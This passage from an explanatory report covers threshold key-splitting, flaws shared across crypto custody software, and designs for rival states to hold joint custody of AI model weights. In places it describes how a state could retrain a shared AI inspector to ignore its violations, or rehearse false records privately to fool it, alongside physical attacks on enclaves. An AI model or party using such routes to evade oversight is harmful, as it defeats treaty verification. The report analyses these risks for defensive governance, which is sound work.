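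Cryptographic programs have shared mistakes too. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw in joint key generation that the firm found while reviewing Chainflip's signing code. The flaw was unrelated to the later theft. Each participant contributes a random curve, and the shares are points on the sum of those curves. If one participant contributes a parabola where the others contribute straight lines, recovering the secret takes three points instead of two. A dishonest participant could raise the threshold unnoticed, even above the number of shareholders, which would lock everyone out. The others could prevent this by counting the coefficients behind each curve. Several separately developed programs for different signing methods had omitted that check.

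### How many versions a scheme needs

Liquid had some software diversity by accident. Narula reports that its nodes were apparently running slightly different versions, and that older versions lacked the flaw, which an attempt to fix another flaw may have introduced. The network split because some nodes rejected the block of transactions that contained the unbacked coins.

The bitcoin withdrawal still went through because 11 of the 15 signers approved it. At most four can have refused, and stopping it would have taken five. A few dissenting nodes can alert anyone watching for disagreement, but they prevent a theft only if they hold enough shares to block it.

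In general, an attacker who exploits a flaw in one version cannot get enough approvals for a theft from that flaw alone if fewer than k shareholders run that version. The scheme also needs k shareholders on other versions to keep working when one version crashes or has to be switched off, so at most n − k shareholders can run any one version. The next table applies both limits to the three services.

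| Scheme | Rule | Most on one version, to prevent theft | Most on one version, to keep working | Fewest versions that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 11 of 15 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| THORChain, vault of 18 | 12 of 18 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | 99 | 50 | 3 |

Two versions would be enough to prevent theft in each case, if they did not share the flaw. Keeping the service available as well takes three or four versions, each with its own developers and reviewers. A project that splits a fixed budget among four versions may review all of them poorly.

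Staggered updates are a cheaper partial measure. If five of Liquid's signers had stayed on an unaffected older version for a few months, they could have refused the withdrawal. The older version might have had other flaws, but these would have exposed only five signers, well short of the 11 needed. Staggered updates would not help against a flaw present in both versions, like the Bitcoin error that lasted eight years. Nodes on different versions may also disagree about which transactions are valid and halt the network, which is inconvenient but better than paying out unbacked coins.

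Mixing software versions is harder when the shareholders must compute a signature together. The corrected version of THORChain's library requires each validator to prove that its lockbox is sound. A validator running it would presumably have rejected the thief's lockbox, but it would also have rejected honest validators whose older software could not supply the proof.

THORChain is considering giving each vault two keys that use different cryptography and must both sign. A thief who broke GG20 would then still need to break the second method, which would have stopped the theft in May. Two keys would do much less against an attack like the one Chainflip describes, because someone who can run code on a validator's machine can copy both shares if they are stored there. Guarding against that as well would require separate machines with different networking software for the two keys. The same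 principle would apply to governments that bought their equipment from a common supplier.

### AI and the search for shared flaws

The cost of finding a flaw in shared software does not rise with the threshold. Suppose that breaking into one validator costs an attacker $10,000 and finding a flaw in a program they all use costs $2 million. An attacker who needs 100 shares would spend $1 million on separate break-ins, which is cheaper than finding the flaw. If better tools cut the cost of finding the flaw to $500,000, exploiting it would be cheaper, and doubling the threshold would widen the gap by raising the cost of separate break-ins to $2 million.

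After the THORChain theft, Ledger's chief technology officer, Charles Guillemet, warned that AI might be making weaknesses in validator systems easier to find (*Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*). He spoke before investigators had established the cause, and his company sells hardware wallets, which are another way to protect keys. His warning is plausible but not evidence that the THORChain attacker used AI.

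THORChain's security team tried to reproduce the attack with the most advanced AI models available. The team already knew where the flaws were and held the compromised shares, but two expert cryptographers still had to work around the clock alongside the models to produce a working demonstration. This suggests that AI alone could not easily have produced the attack in mid-2026, but it does not rule out that a skilled attacker used AI to find it faster.

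THORChain also had an interest in stressing how difficult the attack was. Blockworks reports that an outside researcher known as Banteg published a reproduction of the most likely method on 16 May, the day after the theft. Identifying a likely method is easier than carrying it out against a live network, but the search was evidently much shorter once people knew that an attack existed.

On 31 March, six weeks before the theft, THORChain suspended the programme that paid outsiders to report flaws, because poor AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the security team's time. No one has shown that the programme would have caught this attack. But closing such a programme loses the good reports along with the bad, and gives an attacker who finds a flaw one less reason to report it.

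Defenders can search the same code with the same tools as attackers, and a single fix can protect every shareholder. All of Chainflip's active validators were running a fixed version two days after the theft. But a fix doesn't help if nobody installs it, as happened at THORChain. Attackers can also use published fixes to find weaknesses in older versions, and an AI model that can compare two versions of a program would presumably make this faster.

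No public evidence shows how the Liquid attackers found the caching mistake. The timing alone does not show that AI was involved. AI models were rapidly improving at finding software flaws when the attackers struck, but people found mistakes of this kind long before such models existed. Better evidence would be an account from the attackers that others could check, or an AI provider's records of someone examining Liquid's code before 6 September.

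## How custody of AI weights could be split among states

If governments wanted a trained model that none of them could use or change alone, they could divide control of it much as Chainflip, Liquid and THORChain divided control of coins.

### Why rivals might want to share one model

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of powerful AI, and each wants to check the other's data centres. A human inspector might learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on chips that could prove what work they had done, suggests that an AI agent could eventually inspect the data centres instead and report only its conclusion. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) argues more generally that a capable model could act as a trusted third party between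 people with secrets if it retained nothing it read.

Both states would have to trust this inspector. If one of them kept the weights, it could retrain the model to overlook that state's violations. It could also privately test false records on its copy until it found some that passed. Joint custody is meant to prevent both the retraining and the private testing.

States might also want some control over a model because they fear what its owner will do with it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two institutes that each give the other some control over its own use of a risky technology. It warns that the arrangement is worthless if those with this control shut the system down too often.

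### Splitting the key

The first design encrypts the weights and splits only the key. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while a typical encryption key is 32 bytes long. With Shamir's scheme, each share of the key is about as long as the key. Splitting the weights the same way would give every state a two-terabyte share.

The design works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, splits the key among the states, and destroys the whole key and every unencrypted copy of the weights.
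2. When the states want to run the model, someone loads the encrypted weights onto a computer with an enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner.
3. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware it is and which program it is running. Each state compares this with the program it has approved.
4. Each state that consents encrypts its share so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
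5. Once the enclave has k shares, it rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It sends out the model's answers but not the weights.
6. When the run ends, the enclave erases the key and the decrypted weights.

Most of these parts exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes enclaves on ordinary processors and AI chips. These enclaves encrypt data before it leaves the chip, using keys fused into the hardware. In *TRUCE* (2024), a system for testing models on secret questions, the model's owner encrypts the model for an enclave, which decrypts and runs it. A k-of-n rule changes only the fourth step.

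A small trial has also tested joint approval. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that OpenMined placed a model and a biology dataset in an enclave for the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code that both had approved, in effect a 2-of-2 rule. The evaluation took under two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, so nobody had a reason to attack the enclave.

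*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which enclaves add less than 7% computational overhead. Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips at once. Ansari (2026), citing an earlier report, wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that enclaves on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips. The earlier report also noted that the chipmaker NVIDIA had suggested adding this in its next generation, so the limit may already be out of date.

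The enclave holds the whole key and the whole model while it runs, like the card-reading machine in Shamir's company example, so the effective threshold is 1 for anyone who can break into it.

The states also have to decide how long their approval lasts. If the enclave keeps the key until someone switches it off, three states could approve a run in January and have no say over what the model does in June. A remote stop command would not help much, because the machine's owner can block incoming messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore recommends licences that expire, so that the machine stops unless its licence is renewed. The enclave could erase the key every day unless k states renewed their approval. A shorter period would give the states more control, but would also make a network fault more likely to stop the model.

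### Splitting the computation

The second design never puts the model together. Each state holds a share of every weight, and the states calculate the model's answers jointly.

Suppose one weight in a model is the secret 7 from the example of Shamir's scheme, with shares 10, 2 and 5 and arithmetic modulo 11. The holders can multiply this weight by an input of 4 without seeing the weight. Each holder multiplies their own share by 4, which leaves 7, 8 and 9. Any two of these results fix a line whose value at x = 0 is 6, which is correct because 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 also leaves 6.

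Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. The product of two lines is a parabola, so two points no longer fix it, and the holders have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line. This happens constantly in a language model because each layer has to work on the previous layer's results, which are also secret. Some steps, such as rescaling a list of scores to add up to one, each need several rounds of messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) identifies such steps as the main source of overhead.

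Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models under cryptographic protection. The largest model anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, while the largest public models have about a trillion. That record has stood since 2024. They then projected how long larger models would take to produce each token. The last column below multiplies those times by 1,000 to cover an answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

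| Method | Time per token, 70 billion weights | Time per token, 405 billion weights | 1,000-token answer, 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties helped by a dealer | 115 seconds | 384 seconds | 4.4 days |
| Three parties holding shares | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours | 108 days |
| Two parties, partly encrypted computation | 2.3 hours | 13 hours | 18 months |
| Fully encrypted computation, one query at a time | 4 hours | 23 hours | 2.6 years |

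Without protection, a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. The projections are rough, and test conditions varied so much that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems was directly comparable. They are more reliable for judging the size of the gap than for choosing the best method. The fastest method also needs a dealer who does not collude with either party and who supplies an estimated 4.9 terabytes of key material for each query at the larger size.

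Custody by rival states would probably add more overhead than the table suggests. In the usual two-party arrangement, the provider holds the weights and hides them only from the customer. Splitting the weights as well makes the multiplications take more work. Most systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol, which rivals might not do. Protecting against cheating adds overhead, as do extra participants. In tests described in *Federated Inference* (2026), the delay for one very small model rose from 0.47 seconds with two parties to 1.8 seconds with four, even without any network between them.

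An inspector that answered only "compliant" or "not compliant" would need to produce very few tokens, so a wait of hours might be acceptable. But it would first have to read the evidence, and the three-party figures don't include the time that takes. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, found that most tests of these methods still used models no larger than about the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018. For now, a large model that has to answer questions routinely needs the first design.

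In another version of the second design, a computer works on encrypted weights and inputs that it cannot read, and the states jointly decrypt the answer. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses this kind of encryption with a t-of-N rule, and its participants generate the key together, without a dealer. However, its implementation sets t equal to N, and a maintenance step during the calculation needs a contribution from every participant. A single absent state could therefore stop the model even if fewer than N states were needed to decrypt the answer.

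Both versions remove the machine that holds the whole model, but any k states can still rebuild the weights by pooling their shares.

Another way to divide the weights, which takes much less computation, is to give each party some of them in readable form. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much training it would take to replace a missing part, using an image classifier and game-playing programs. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position. This method lacks Shamir's guarantee that too few shares reveal nothing, and it deters only parties that find the retraining too expensive, which may not include a state with large data centres of its own.

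### Running, copying, updating and deleting

With a plain split key, one threshold, k, covers every use of the model. Any k states can rebuild the key, decrypt the weights, and then run, copy or retrain the model. Even if the states agree to send their shares only to a program that never exports the weights, any k of them could still send their shares to a different program.

To set separate thresholds for different uses, the states need another mechanism that can distinguish those uses. For example, five states could encrypt the weights twice. They would split the first key under a 3-of-5 rule and lock the second in hardware that releases it only to a program signed by all five. Any three states could then run the model, but copying the weights would take all five, as long as the hardware was secure.

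**Running** the model is how it inspects treaty compliance, so a run should not be too easy to block. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a state that is breaking the treaty needs only two allies to prevent an inspection. A lower threshold makes inspections harder to block, but it also makes it easier to test false records in private, because fewer states have to agree to a run. The approved program could limit the number of runs per day, which would slow down anyone trying thousands of false records.

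**Copying** the encrypted file needs nobody's permission, and spare copies protect against fire or sabotage. A threshold can only control access to the decrypted weights. Releasing the decrypted weights can't be undone, which is a reason to give release the highest threshold of the four.

**Updating** covers both the weights and the program that runs them. If three states can update an inspector, they can train it to ignore their own violations. If an update requires all five, any one can block an urgent security fix. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the same problem for rules built into AI chips. In its basic arrangement, every approving state must sign a change, each version expires after a period such as three months, and a majority can extend the current version. One state can then block a change, but it cannot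 shut down the chips by refusing to sign anything. The same arrangement would work for a model.

**Deleting** the model takes a minimum number of states, even if nobody sets one. In a k-of-n scheme, once n − k + 1 states have destroyed their shares, too few remain to rebuild the key, and the model is lost unless an unencrypted copy exists somewhere. That takes three states in a 3-of-5 scheme and four in a 6-of-9 scheme. The other states could not stop them, and might not believe the shares were gone, since no state can prove that it kept no copy.

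### Published proposals

The most specific plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, which defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding members would build it together: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, and two-thirds of them, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decryption. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's scheme "or a similar method".

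The stated purpose is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. For the same reason, leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. In a variant described in a footnote, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them. Both measures would stop computers without deleting any weights, and the plan has no rule for deleting them.

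The rule for decrypting the weights counts founders equally, while votes depend on investment, which gives the United States 52%. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any such decision, but six other founders could still decrypt the weights against its wishes. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes and does not mention splitting the weights. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

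Forethought appears to be the only group to name both the shareholders and the threshold for a model's key, and its shareholders are allies. China could join the project but would not be a founder, so it would hold no share.

Most proposals that do involve rivals concern chips. Aarne and Petrie consider k-of-n voting on the rules that chips enforce, but they expect major states to insist on a veto because others could combine to outvote them. They do not name the states or choose a number. Ansari reviews proposals under which a large training run could start only after every required party had signed. He calls the idea "speculative" because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who should sign or what happens when a signatory fails to respond. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) comes closer to custody of weights. It describes shared model governance, in which all parties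 must agree before a model is trained or run, as a research problem, and lists shared weights and encrypted computation among the possible methods.

Other plans would protect whole copies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied project that would keep the weights in one secure cluster or transfer them to licensed bodies in each participating country. The second option lets every member use the model without asking the others, but it gives a thief more targets. If nine countries each held a copy with the illustrative 5% yearly risk of a breach, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year would be 37%.

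*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights at a few sites whose security another party could verify. It cites research suggesting that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the research organisation RAND found that companies may be unable to keep weights from such states without government help. Under joint custody, the governments providing that help would also be the most likely to steal the weights. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead aims mainly to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

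### How weights differ from coins

A theft of weights is harder to undo than a theft of coins. Liquid's attackers returned most of the bitcoin they had taken and so no longer had it, but a thief who returned a disk of weights could keep a copy, and nobody could check. Investigators could follow the coins stolen from Ronin on a public blockchain, whereas copied weights leave no public trail. A company can also repay its customers with other money, as Sky Mavis mostly did, but no payment restores a state's control over who can use the weights.

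The owners might never find out that the weights had been copied, because the original model would keep working as before. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft, even though the coins were gone.

Two differences favour the owners of weights. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and the thief needs hardware to run it. The hardware is a small obstacle for a state, since 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the two-terabyte model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a warning that stolen weights can sometimes give a thief the full model at "a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

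Changing the key also protects an encrypted model less than it protects a wallet. If someone steals two keys from a 5-of-9 wallet, the owners can make those keys useless by moving the coins to a new wallet. Re-encrypting a model doesn't affect copies that were already stolen, which the old key still opens. The old key shares therefore have to stay secret for as long as the model matters.

Suppose a thief has the encrypted file, its old key was split under a 6-of-9 rule, and each holder independently has a 5% chance per year of leaking its old share to the thief. After ten years, the thief has about a 10% chance of holding at least six shares. If at least four holders had erased their old shares before any leaked, the thief could not have opened the file. Erasing old shares is therefore as important as issuing new ones, although no state can verify that another has done it. The encrypted file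 also needs guarding, even though it is useless without the key.

Running a model also exposes its weights more than signing with a hardware wallet exposes a key. Under the first design, the weights sit decrypted inside a machine while the model runs, and a popular model may run on thousands of machines. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a model "may only require compromising one device". If each of 1,000 machines had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being successfully attacked in a year, the chance of losing the weights that year would be 9.5%. Limiting how much data can leave each site could reduce that risk.

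### Copies kept from before the split

Whoever trained the model had all the weights before the key was split, and may have kept them. Copies could survive in backups, in snapshots saved during training, or on an engineer's disk. A state with such a copy needs no shares to use the model, while its partners still need k. In the inspection example, that state could keep rehearsing in private, and the others would trust the results because they believed no state could rehearse.

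A dealer who splits a key has the same advantage, but key holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. Doing the same for a model would mean training it entirely as a joint computation, and even running a finished model that way is thousands of times too slow.

A more practical approach is to track the weights from the beginning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that log every transfer and encrypt data so that only the intended chip can read it. A developer could then prove that the weights had only ever gone to a listed set of chips, and that none of those chips had passed them on. This requires training the model on such chips, so a developer could not prove it for a model that already exists. Ansari thinks the design still needs research and development.

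States could instead train the model in enclaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as possible in principle but harder than running a finished model in one. States could also post their own inspectors at the data centre during training. Inspectors might catch someone removing a disk but would find it harder to notice someone sending a copy over the network.

Even a developer that deleted every copy of the weights could still use its data, methods and staff to train a similar model. That would cost far more than keeping a copy, and the new model would be less useful for rehearsing against the inspector because it would not have exactly the same blind spots. The states can also make an old copy less useful by continuing to train the shared model after the split. Each update would make the old copy a poorer guide to the model in use, provided that the state with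 the copy did not also carry out the updates.

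## Common suppliers and shared hardware among rival states

Five rival states could keep their shares of a model's key in five capitals, under separate staff, and still buy the equipment that stores them from one company. A thief who broke into that company, or a government that gave it orders, might collect several shares at once. A state can avoid this by building its own storage, which could be as simple as a slip of paper, because a share can be written in 64 characters.

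The model itself is harder to protect because, in the first custody design, k states send their shares to one enclave, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights. All k states then depend on a machine that at most one of them built.

### What each supplier could expose

The next table lists the equipment in order, from storing a share to running the model. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it without revealing it. Firmware is the software built into a device. Accelerators are the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The table assumes the thief already has the encrypted weights, so k shares are enough to decrypt them.

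| Supplier | What one failure could expose |
|---|---|
| Security module or its firmware | One share if one state uses the product, k shares if k states do |
| Cryptographic library | The same, or the whole key if the flaw is in the program that splits or rebuilds it |
| Processor with the enclave | The key and the assembled weights |
| Accelerator chips | The assembled weights |
| Cloud operator | k shares if it stores them for k states, or the assembled weights if it hosts the model and can defeat the enclave |
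| AI developer | The assembled weights, if it kept a copy or its program leaks them |

The states can limit how many of them use each supplier of modules and libraries, as with software versions. In a 6-of-9 scheme, a limit of five states per supplier prevents theft through any one supplier, and a limit of three also keeps the scheme working if one supplier fails. A supplier secretly owned by a shareholder is more dangerous because its owner already has one share, so it should serve no more than four other states.

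### Crypto AG and the Infineon flaw

Spy agencies have secretly owned a supplier before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. According to the German broadcaster DW, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, rigged the machines from 1970 so that they could read the customers' messages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company first made a deal with the CIA in the 1950s, that the agencies took full control two decades later, and that the company lasted until 2018. Journalists revealed the arrangement in February 2020.

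Crypto AG's customers included the nuclear rivals India and Pakistan, according to a Washington Post report quoted by SecureWorld. If both had protected key shares with the company's machines, the same two intelligence services might have obtained both shares, even though an auditor looking for shareholders likely to collude would probably not have started with India and Pakistan. Neither the Soviet Union nor China bought from the company, so refusing foreign equipment offers some protection to states that can make their own.

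An honest supplier can cause similar damage by mistake. In 2017 researchers disclosed that a library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak RSA keys. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, without touching the device that held it. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected Estonian identity cards issued after 16 October 2014. Help Net Security's *Estonia blocks certificates on 760,000 ID cards due to identity theft risk* (2017) reports that Estonia scheduled the blocking of the cards' certificates for midnight on 3 November 2017.

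Estonia had bought its cards from Gemalto and its predecessor Trub, so a list of direct suppliers would not have included Infineon. EDRi (2017), a digital rights organisation, notes that the flaw also affected Slovakia's identity system. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) put the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more.

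EDRi reports that Estonia's police at first called the cards "completely secure", although the country had received a private warning a month and a half earlier. Researchers then announced a version of the attack that could be more than ten times as efficient in some cases, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017). States that share a supplier may therefore have little time to agree on a response, and some may prefer not to admit the problem.

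In joint custody, a weak key of this type would be most dangerous in the enclave. The states encrypt their shares for the enclave, so a thief who could calculate the enclave's private key could read k shares using only recordings of k states' messages, even if every state had stored its share perfectly.

### A security module built from suspect chips

Certification does not guarantee that a security module is safe. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite a hardware expert who said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they obtained. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device. Firmware is another weak point, because the vendor normally approves it and could approve a malicious version. Baker and colleagues think that a customer who distrusts the vendor may be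 able to give this power to someone else. The customer would then have to check and approve every urgent fix.

A state can also apply the threshold idea inside its own module. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a module built from 120 smart-card chips. The chips work in groups, and each chip in a group generates its own part of a key. Each chip first sends the others a hash of its public contribution, and reveals the contribution only after receiving all their hashes, so that a compromised chip cannot set its part to cancel out the others. The key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised.

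If three chips come from different suppliers, and each supplier has an illustrative 5% chance of having planted a back door, the chance that all three chips have one is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Decrypting or signing took less than 1% longer with a group of chips than with one, and 40 groups of three together managed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. But every chip in a group has to take part, so one faulty chip stops the group.

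The chips still run the same program, and the same operator sets them up. Mavroudis and colleagues also warn that if one company designed all the chips, using several factories protects only against tampering during manufacture. A 1% chance of a fault shared by all the chips would raise the risk about 80-fold, from 0.0125% to about 1%.

A state could use such a module for its share, but not to run the model. A model with a trillion weights can need about a trillion multiplications for each token, far more than 120 smart cards can do.

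### Enclaves and the state that hosts them

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a processor and its memory. The enclave encrypts what it puts in memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted pattern, which can reveal the contents. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works with its successor, DDR5, and with the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. In 2026 the researchers said that nearly all commercially available server enclaves were affected.

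According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies on an Intel or AMD enclave. This is worse for joint custody than a leak from one machine, because someone with a stolen attestation key could run an ordinary program and present a certificate identifying it as the approved program in a genuine enclave. States that checked the certificate would then send their shares to the thief. They could accept certificates only from inspected machines, but this would not help if the stolen key came from one of those machines.

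Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain "out of scope" for its enclaves. AMD takes the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks. In response to the Battering RAM attack, Intel urged customers to guard their machines and pointed to an additional encryption feature in some of its processors. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers who found the attack confirmed that software and firmware updates could not stop it.

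Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. A partial explanation, quoted in a reader's comment there, is that early enclaves protected at most 256 megabytes of memory and could use a stronger encryption method that would be too slow for today's server enclaves, which often cover terabytes. If so, a small enclave could protect the 32-byte key better than a large one could protect the two-terabyte model.

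The makers' exclusion may be acceptable to a business that rents machines from a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but it is not acceptable between rival states. The state that hosts the machine has physical access to it, plenty of time, and a strong motive. Unless the other states also guard the machine, the host can defeat the scheme alone, whatever the value of k.

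A commercial cloud operator would have the same access, and its government might order it to cooperate. Moving the machine to a neutral country would only change which government could give that order. Each state could instead post guards around the machine, so that nobody could open it without the other states seeing. The guards could not detect a device the supplier had installed before delivery.

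### Nvidia's chips and the factories behind them

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip made for sale in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator worried someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded that Nvidia explain their "backdoor safety risks". The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

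Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The dispute is good evidence of distrust, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the chips have a back door, because Nvidia had sales to protect and the regulator may have wanted to encourage the use of Chinese chips.

Of the alleged features, only remote access to the chip's memory could expose a shared model's weights. Tracking would reveal where the model was running, and a remote shutdown would let someone stop it. Some proposals for controlling AI rely on similar features, with chips that log every transfer or stop working without a renewed licence. A government that suspects a supplier of hiding such features in its chips may not accept disclosed ones from that supplier.

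Buyers of several brands of chip may still depend on a common supplier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins AI chips to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this concentration useful because a treaty's inspectors would have only a few factories to watch.

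These suppliers pose different dangers to the weights. ASML's machines print patterns that other companies provide, so it is hard to see how ASML could plant a back door in one customer's chip. If ASML stopped deliveries, the states would have trouble getting new chips, but their existing ones would keep working. TSMC makes the chips and could more easily alter them. Nine states that each used a different chip design could therefore still depend on one factory to keep the weights secret.

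### Designing and inspecting a machine together

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" for cases in which one state inspects another's AI. The inspecting state supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls what leaves the building, so it can prevent theft. This division works because the two states fear different things. When states own a model jointly, each fears both theft and false answers, so none would want another to supply all the chips.

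The states can still share control of what data leaves the building. Each could put its own limiter on the outgoing cable, one after another, so that data would have to pass through all of them to get out. At one megabyte a day, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 5,500 years. But the 32-byte key would fit in a single answer, and anyone with the encrypted file could use that key to decrypt the weights. The enclave should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, although a back door in the hardware might already have copied it.

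Baker and colleagues suggest that devices for monitoring AI chips use a simple, open design that all parties have examined and perhaps developed together, with each side overseeing manufacture. They warn that this would be harder for complete processors, because the owners would have to disclose valuable designs. They estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A single shared model needs far fewer chips. A thousand at that price would cost $30 million, plus the much larger cost of developing a new design.

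The states would also need to examine the software. According to Baker and colleagues, the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, in which people found over 1,000 security flaws in recent years. Some hypervisors, which isolate programs running on the same machine from each other, have only tens of thousands of lines, which each state could give to its own reviewers. The states would then rely less on the AI developer to vouch for the program, but they would rely on it just as much for the model, because a trillion weights have no readable source code. If every state approved an update on the developer's word, requiring all five signatures would add little protection.

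Even a perfect design offers no protection if the factory builds something different. Inspectors can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so they can test only a sample. If they choose the sample at random after production, the factory cannot know which chips to leave unaltered.

Suppose the states buy 1,000 chips and destroy 100 of them, at a cost of $3 million for the chips alone. The chance of including at least one altered chip depends on how many there are:

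| Altered chips among the 1,000 | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | More than 99.99% |

The test is therefore good at finding a change made to every chip but could easily miss a change made to only one. Because a large model runs on many chips, a single altered chip might hold only part of the weights, but it could be enough if it handled the key. Inspectors also have to recognise the alteration. Baker and colleagues say modern chips can have up to 100 layers. They suggest saving time by exposing a different layer on each of many copies, but this would reveal only one layer of each copy, making a rare change even easier to miss.

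Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples. Its developers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The states would also have to guard the untested chips until installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests inspectors and cameras in factories, interviews with employees, and records of every transfer between companies. Even then, every state would depend on the same design and perhaps the same factory, so a mistake that all the reviewers missed would expose the whole model.

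### Thirty years of nuclear inspection equipment

Arms-control researchers have long tried to build a computer that two rivals can both trust. Under a future disarmament treaty, an inspector might measure a warhead's radiation to check that it is genuine before its owner dismantles it. The full measurement would reveal design secrets, so a device called an information barrier would process it and show only "pass" or "fail". The owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged it.

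Kütt and Glaser wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted radiation measurement system. American laboratories had built several, including one for an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. The inspector and the weapon's owner have conflicting needs, because the inspector may want to examine the device after the test, when the owner is most worried about what it has recorded.

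Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and reconstructed the whole circuit. The processor's designers worked in the 1970s, before anyone had thought of this inspection system, so they could hardly have planted a back door for it. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. In tests with laboratory radiation sources, the prototype distinguished two slightly different objects after measuring each for two or three minutes.

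The prototype still needed two new circuit boards, and Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm that the old chips were authentic. A shared model also cannot run on such hardware, because it needs current processors, which have billions of transistors. Old processors might handle smaller jobs, such as checking that k states have approved a run before releasing a key, but they could not protect the weights after decryption.

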